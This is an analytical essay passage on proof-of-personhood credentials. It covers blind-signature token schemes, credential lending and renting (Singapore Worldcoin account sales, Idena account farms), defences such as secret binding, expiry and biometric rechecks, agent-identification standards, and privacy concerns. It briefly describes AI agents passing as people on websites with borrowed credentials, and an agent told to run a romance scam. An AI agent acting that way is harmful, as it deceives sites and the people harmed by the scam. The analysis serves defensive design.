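The wallet credential doesn't yet meet the second of Adler and colleagues' requirements, because sites that receive it in the ordinary way can recognise it and link the visits. From 24 December 2026, every organisation that wants to ask a wallet for data must also register first, which is impractical for millions of small websites. Porcelli proposes putting one registered issuer between wallets and websites. The issuer would check the wallet once per period and sign a fixed number of tokens, k, using blind signatures, which let it sign tokens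 without seeing them. The browser would use one token per site visit. The issuer couldn't recognise the token later, and the site would learn only that it was valid.

Porcelli's scheme is still a design, and it depends on wallets that are only now becoming available. Browser makers have a rival proposal, PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026. It would base anonymous credentials on something hard to duplicate, such as a subscription or phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user. Mumbai police seized 669 SIM cards from one alleged supplier of WhatsApp accounts, which supports the objection.

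### The argument from lending

All of these systems face the same objection:

1. A valid proof shows that an issuer once enrolled a person and that the current visitor can use that person's credential.
2. The enrolled person can let somebody else use it. They can sell it, rent it out, or approve every prompt that an AI agent sends them.
3. The site can't detect this, because the proof hides everything about the holder except that the credential is valid.
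4. Therefore a valid proof doesn't show that a person is present in the session or in control of it.

Supporters of these systems largely accept the argument. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent and tells it to run a romance scam. Porcelli makes tolerating delegation a design goal and concedes that a rented token looks exactly like one its owner has lent to a program. Of the four claims, humanity is true only in the sense that a human enrolled. Presence is unproven, and consent depends on what the lender knows.

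Supporters reply that a credential can limit the scale of abuse even if it doesn't prove that its owner is present. A dating scammer, for example, would have one profile instead of a thousand. That limit holds only if credentials are hard to collect, so the disagreement is about how readily people will hand theirs over, and at what price.

A person who lends their proof of personhood resembles the willing prover in a terrorist fraud. Protocols deter that prover by ensuring that helping the attacker reveals the prover's valuable key. But a credential that only proves its holder is a person may be worth very little to someone who seldom uses it, so the risk of revealing it may not deter them.

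### What people have accepted for their credentials

In 2024 people queued in the basement of a Singapore shopping mall to have their eyes scanned for Worldcoin, as World was then called. Many were migrant workers who seemed to be following instructions from human agents with no apparent direct link to the project. The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reports that one worker said each of them received about $45 in cash (probably Singapore dollars, or about US$34) for handing over the new account and its tokens. According to the Singapore Police Force (2024), officers arrested five people and seized more than 200 mobile phones.

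Buyers received a cryptocurrency payment along with the credential, so the price doesn't show what the credential alone would sell for. They may have wanted only the cryptocurrency.

Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019, is better documented because its public records show how payments moved. It aimed to give every verified person one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, members around the world had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. They all took the test at the same moment, so hardly anyone could keep up more than one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, which ended in May 2022.

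Operators paid people to take the test instead. Groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which implied that one party held all their keys. Some operators had modified Idena's software so that the people solving the puzzles never saw the key to their own account. One operator admitted to finding more than 500 participants, and another in Indonesia ran over 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Each account typically earned $2 to $14 per round.

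The records don't show how much of this the participants received, or how many of them were victims. Some operators said they served willing members who didn't want the trouble of running their own software. A photograph from one operator shows children taking part. They may have been paid or may have thought it was a game. Two of the three researchers hold Idena's tokens, and one of them founded the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

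### Making a lender lose something

The most direct deterrent to lending a credential is what cryptographers call all-or-nothing sharing. The designer ties the credential to something else the holder values, so the holder can't lend one without the other. Someone who would sell a proof of personhood for $34 might hesitate if the sale also gave the buyer access to their savings account.

*Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and colleagues, 2024) describes anonymous tokens that a client can redeem only by knowing a valuable "insurance secret". C4DT's project page on the approach, *non/transferable anonymous tokens*, explains that a client can't sell such a token without also giving the buyer the secret.

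Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, found a gap in this approach. The seller can keep the secret and stay available to help the buyer redeem the token, as in a terrorist fraud. Their protocol lets the buyer steal the secret undetected whenever the seller helps. Selling assistance then becomes as risky as selling the secret, because the seller has to trust a stranger with an incentive to cheat.

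Idena had already tried to make sales risky for the buyer instead. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Withdrawing the stake closed the account, and a seller who had kept a copy of the key could do this at any time after the sale. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit the stake with discouraging trade in accounts, but it didn't prevent renting. An operator who controlled the key from the beginning didn't face this risk, because the participant had never seen the key.

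The same workaround would defeat Kretzler and Li's protocol only if the operator held the insurance secret from the start, which is hard if the secret belongs to something the person already owned. The protocol may not deter poor recruits who have no secret worth stealing, and a victim who believes that a job application requires the credential could lose much more than an account. Tying a credential to people's savings also makes it more costly to lose a phone or fall for a scam. Porcelli adds that nobody has fitted this protocol or a related one to the existing token standard without new cryptography in the wallet.

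Biometric re-checks try to keep the credential with its owner. World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. According to *BioBind* (2026), World has also drafted a specification for protected cloud software that compares the face and signs the result, and a second draft ties that result to the user's credential and the website's current challenge. Both were still drafts at the end of October 2026.

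A repeat face check would defeat the Singapore buyers if the workers had gone home by the time a site requested it. But the buyers could pay the workers to come back, like the stand-ins hired to pass banks' liveness checks. An owner approving an agent's requests from home would pass every time. The cloud version also sends raw face images to a server, which gives up some of the privacy that makes these credentials attractive.

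Expiry is simpler, and Adler and colleagues require either expiry or regular re-authentication. Once a credential expires, a buyer must go back to the seller to keep using it, so a one-off sale becomes a rental. Idena shows that many people will return every few weeks for small sums. Frequent renewal also burdens honest holders, who get nothing for their time.

Websites or the law can penalize people who lend their credentials. A site can block the pseudonym of an account that breaks its rules, but this doesn't affect a lender who never meant to use that site. The issuer could cancel the whole credential if sites reported abuse, but unlinkability prevents this. In Porcelli's design, the site doesn't know who its visitors are, and the issuer knows who collects tokens but not where they use them. One proposal he cites would reveal a token's owner after more than a set number of uses in one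 place. It would catch people who overuse a credential but not those who rent it out within the limit.

The maximum penalty the Singapore police mentioned was a fine of $125,000 and three years in prison for running a payment service without a licence, which applies to dealers, not to workers in the queue. But the police warned that people who give away or sell accounts will be held liable if others use them for crime. The police could act partly because recruitment took place in a public mall. They would have a harder time finding someone who rents out a credential from a phone at home.

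### The price of ten thousand accounts

If a site allows one account per credential, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts must recruit 10,000 people. No system makes extra keys impossible to obtain, so *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a system by how much an attacker must pay for each additional key.

The table compares the rental price with the cost of CAPTCHA answers. The rental price is an estimate that assumes an Idena participant in Indonesia earned the median local wage of $0.72 an hour for half an hour of work, the time Ohlhaver and colleagues allow per round.

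| What the attacker buys | Unit price | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA passes at the 2021 farm price | $0.0034 | $34 |
| Credentials rented for one Idena round | $0.36 | $3,600 |
| Credentials bought at the Singapore price | $34 | $340,000 |

Recruiting one person in Singapore would cost the attacker at least as much as buying all 10,000 CAPTCHA passes. A limit of one account per person therefore makes many kinds of abuse unprofitable. An email account that sends a thousand spam messages before it closes brings in about one cent, and even the Murakami raffle entry was worth only about 49 cents. The limit wouldn't stop the poster on RentAHuman who offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

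The large total assumes that the attacker uses each credential once. Per-site pseudonyms let the same credential open a new account on every site, and the sites can't link those accounts. An attacker who used the 10,000 credentials on 50 sites would pay 68 cents per account. Renting could cost even less. With one round every two weeks, a year of Idena-style rentals would cost about $94,000, so credentials that expire aren't necessarily expensive to control.

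Recruiting also gets harder with scale. Ten thousand people are about seven times as many as the Indonesian operator had, and each of them could talk to the police. A CAPTCHA farm can supply ten thousand passes within minutes without recruiting anyone new.

The limit must also apply to people, not just credentials. Porcelli points out that current European wallet designs let a user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, delete them and create new ones. The user could then collect a fresh allowance of tokens with each new pseudonym, without recruiting anyone. The wallet's designers plan to add a limited pseudonym, but the current version doesn't support it.

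### Agents that identify themselves

Agents with legitimate business on a website may not need a person's credential, because the site can admit them as agents. This is the open delegation described in the first section. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key in a directory, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The website looks up the key and decides whether to admit, restrict or refuse that operator's agents. The working group developing the standard has left the user behind the request out of scope.

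Other proposals also record the user. One that Porcelli cites, for authenticated delegation, extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. A credential under this proposal could state that Alice has authorised a particular agent to buy up to two concert tickets for no more than €100 before Friday. The seller could then refuse a third ticket. If the agent did something Alice hadn't authorised, the credential would be a record of the limits she had set.

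Adler and colleagues suggest a version that keeps Alice anonymous. Her agent would carry a proof that a real person stands behind it, and a site could suspend that person's pseudonym if the agent misbehaved. But someone the agent has harmed can't sue a pseudonym, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some uses will need a way to identify the person behind the agent.

All of this is at an early stage in 2026. The latest draft of Web Bot Auth dates from 29 October, and the standard isn't finished. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has launched tools for banks that include checks on agents. EconoTimes reports that World has also outlined wider checks for agents acting on a person's behalf, but only as possibilities.

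Adler and colleagues expect voluntary declaration to spread, based on an argument from economics. If an agent gains by revealing that its owner is trustworthy, it will do so, and agents that reveal nothing will eventually look as if they have something to hide.

The argument works among agents that everyone knows to be agents. But an undeclared agent in an ordinary browser looks like a person, and people don't sign their requests either. If 100 visitors include 60 people, 20 declared agents and 20 undeclared ones, the site still has to separate the 60 people from the 20 undeclared agents. Signatures make the sorting easier but don't affect the agents most likely to cause trouble.

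A site could close this gap by demanding a personhood credential from every visitor without a signature. An undeclared agent would then need a credential, which its user could lend it. Each user could lend credentials to only a limited number of undeclared agents, but a site that wanted no agents at all would still fail to keep them out.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

Requiring proof of personhood affects many people who have never misused a website. The privacy objection is most serious for biometric systems, because a person can't replace their irises after a leak. DL News reported in 2024 that Spain and Portugal had banned Worldcoin that year over data privacy and that officials in Hong Kong had raided six of its operators. Kenya dropped a long investigation. Governments have since lifted some restrictions on the project, according to Adler and colleagues.

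In September 2026 criminals offered for sale more than 170 million scans of identity documents, allegedly from the verification company IDScan.net. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the breach strengthens the case for credentials that disclose less. The argument is strong for websites that collect copies of passports, because a site that receives only a valid token has nothing comparable to lose. It is weaker for the issuer, which still has to know enough to recognise someone who tries to enrol twice. Under Porcelli's scheme, a government that also ran the issuer would learn who had collected tokens and how often, though not which sites they visited. Websites could still link visits through a visitor's network address.

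Any root of trust leaves some people out. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification document. Europe's wallets exclude non-residents and anyone without a suitable device, and World's system excludes people who can't reach an Orb or don't want a scan. Adler and colleagues propose keeping credentials optional for basic services and having several kinds of issuer, so that someone without a passport could enrol another way. But when a check is optional, bots can avoid it too, as with passkeys and text-message codes.

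*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) criticises systems that derive voting rights from identity documents, because people can lose their identity, have it stolen or be coerced. It argues that participation should be a right of every real person, whatever documents they hold. A government-issued personhood credential only partly meets this standard, because a person whose underlying identity document is revoked can no longer get new tokens.

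The third objection is that whoever issues credentials can decide who counts as a person online, and a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* accepts the need for such proof but calls it "constitutional infrastructure" that will shape who can act and speak. The same concern applies to World, a private issuer whose co-founder also runs a company whose agents increase the demand for proof that someone is human. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist.

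Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, each limited to one credential per person. People could then choose whom to trust, and a site could stop accepting an issuer that cheats. But this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts, and an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs 2,000 recruits instead of 10,000. If each recruit sold all five credentials for the Singapore price of one, the attacker's cost would fall from $340,000 to $68,000, still about 2,000 times the cost of the CAPTCHA passes.
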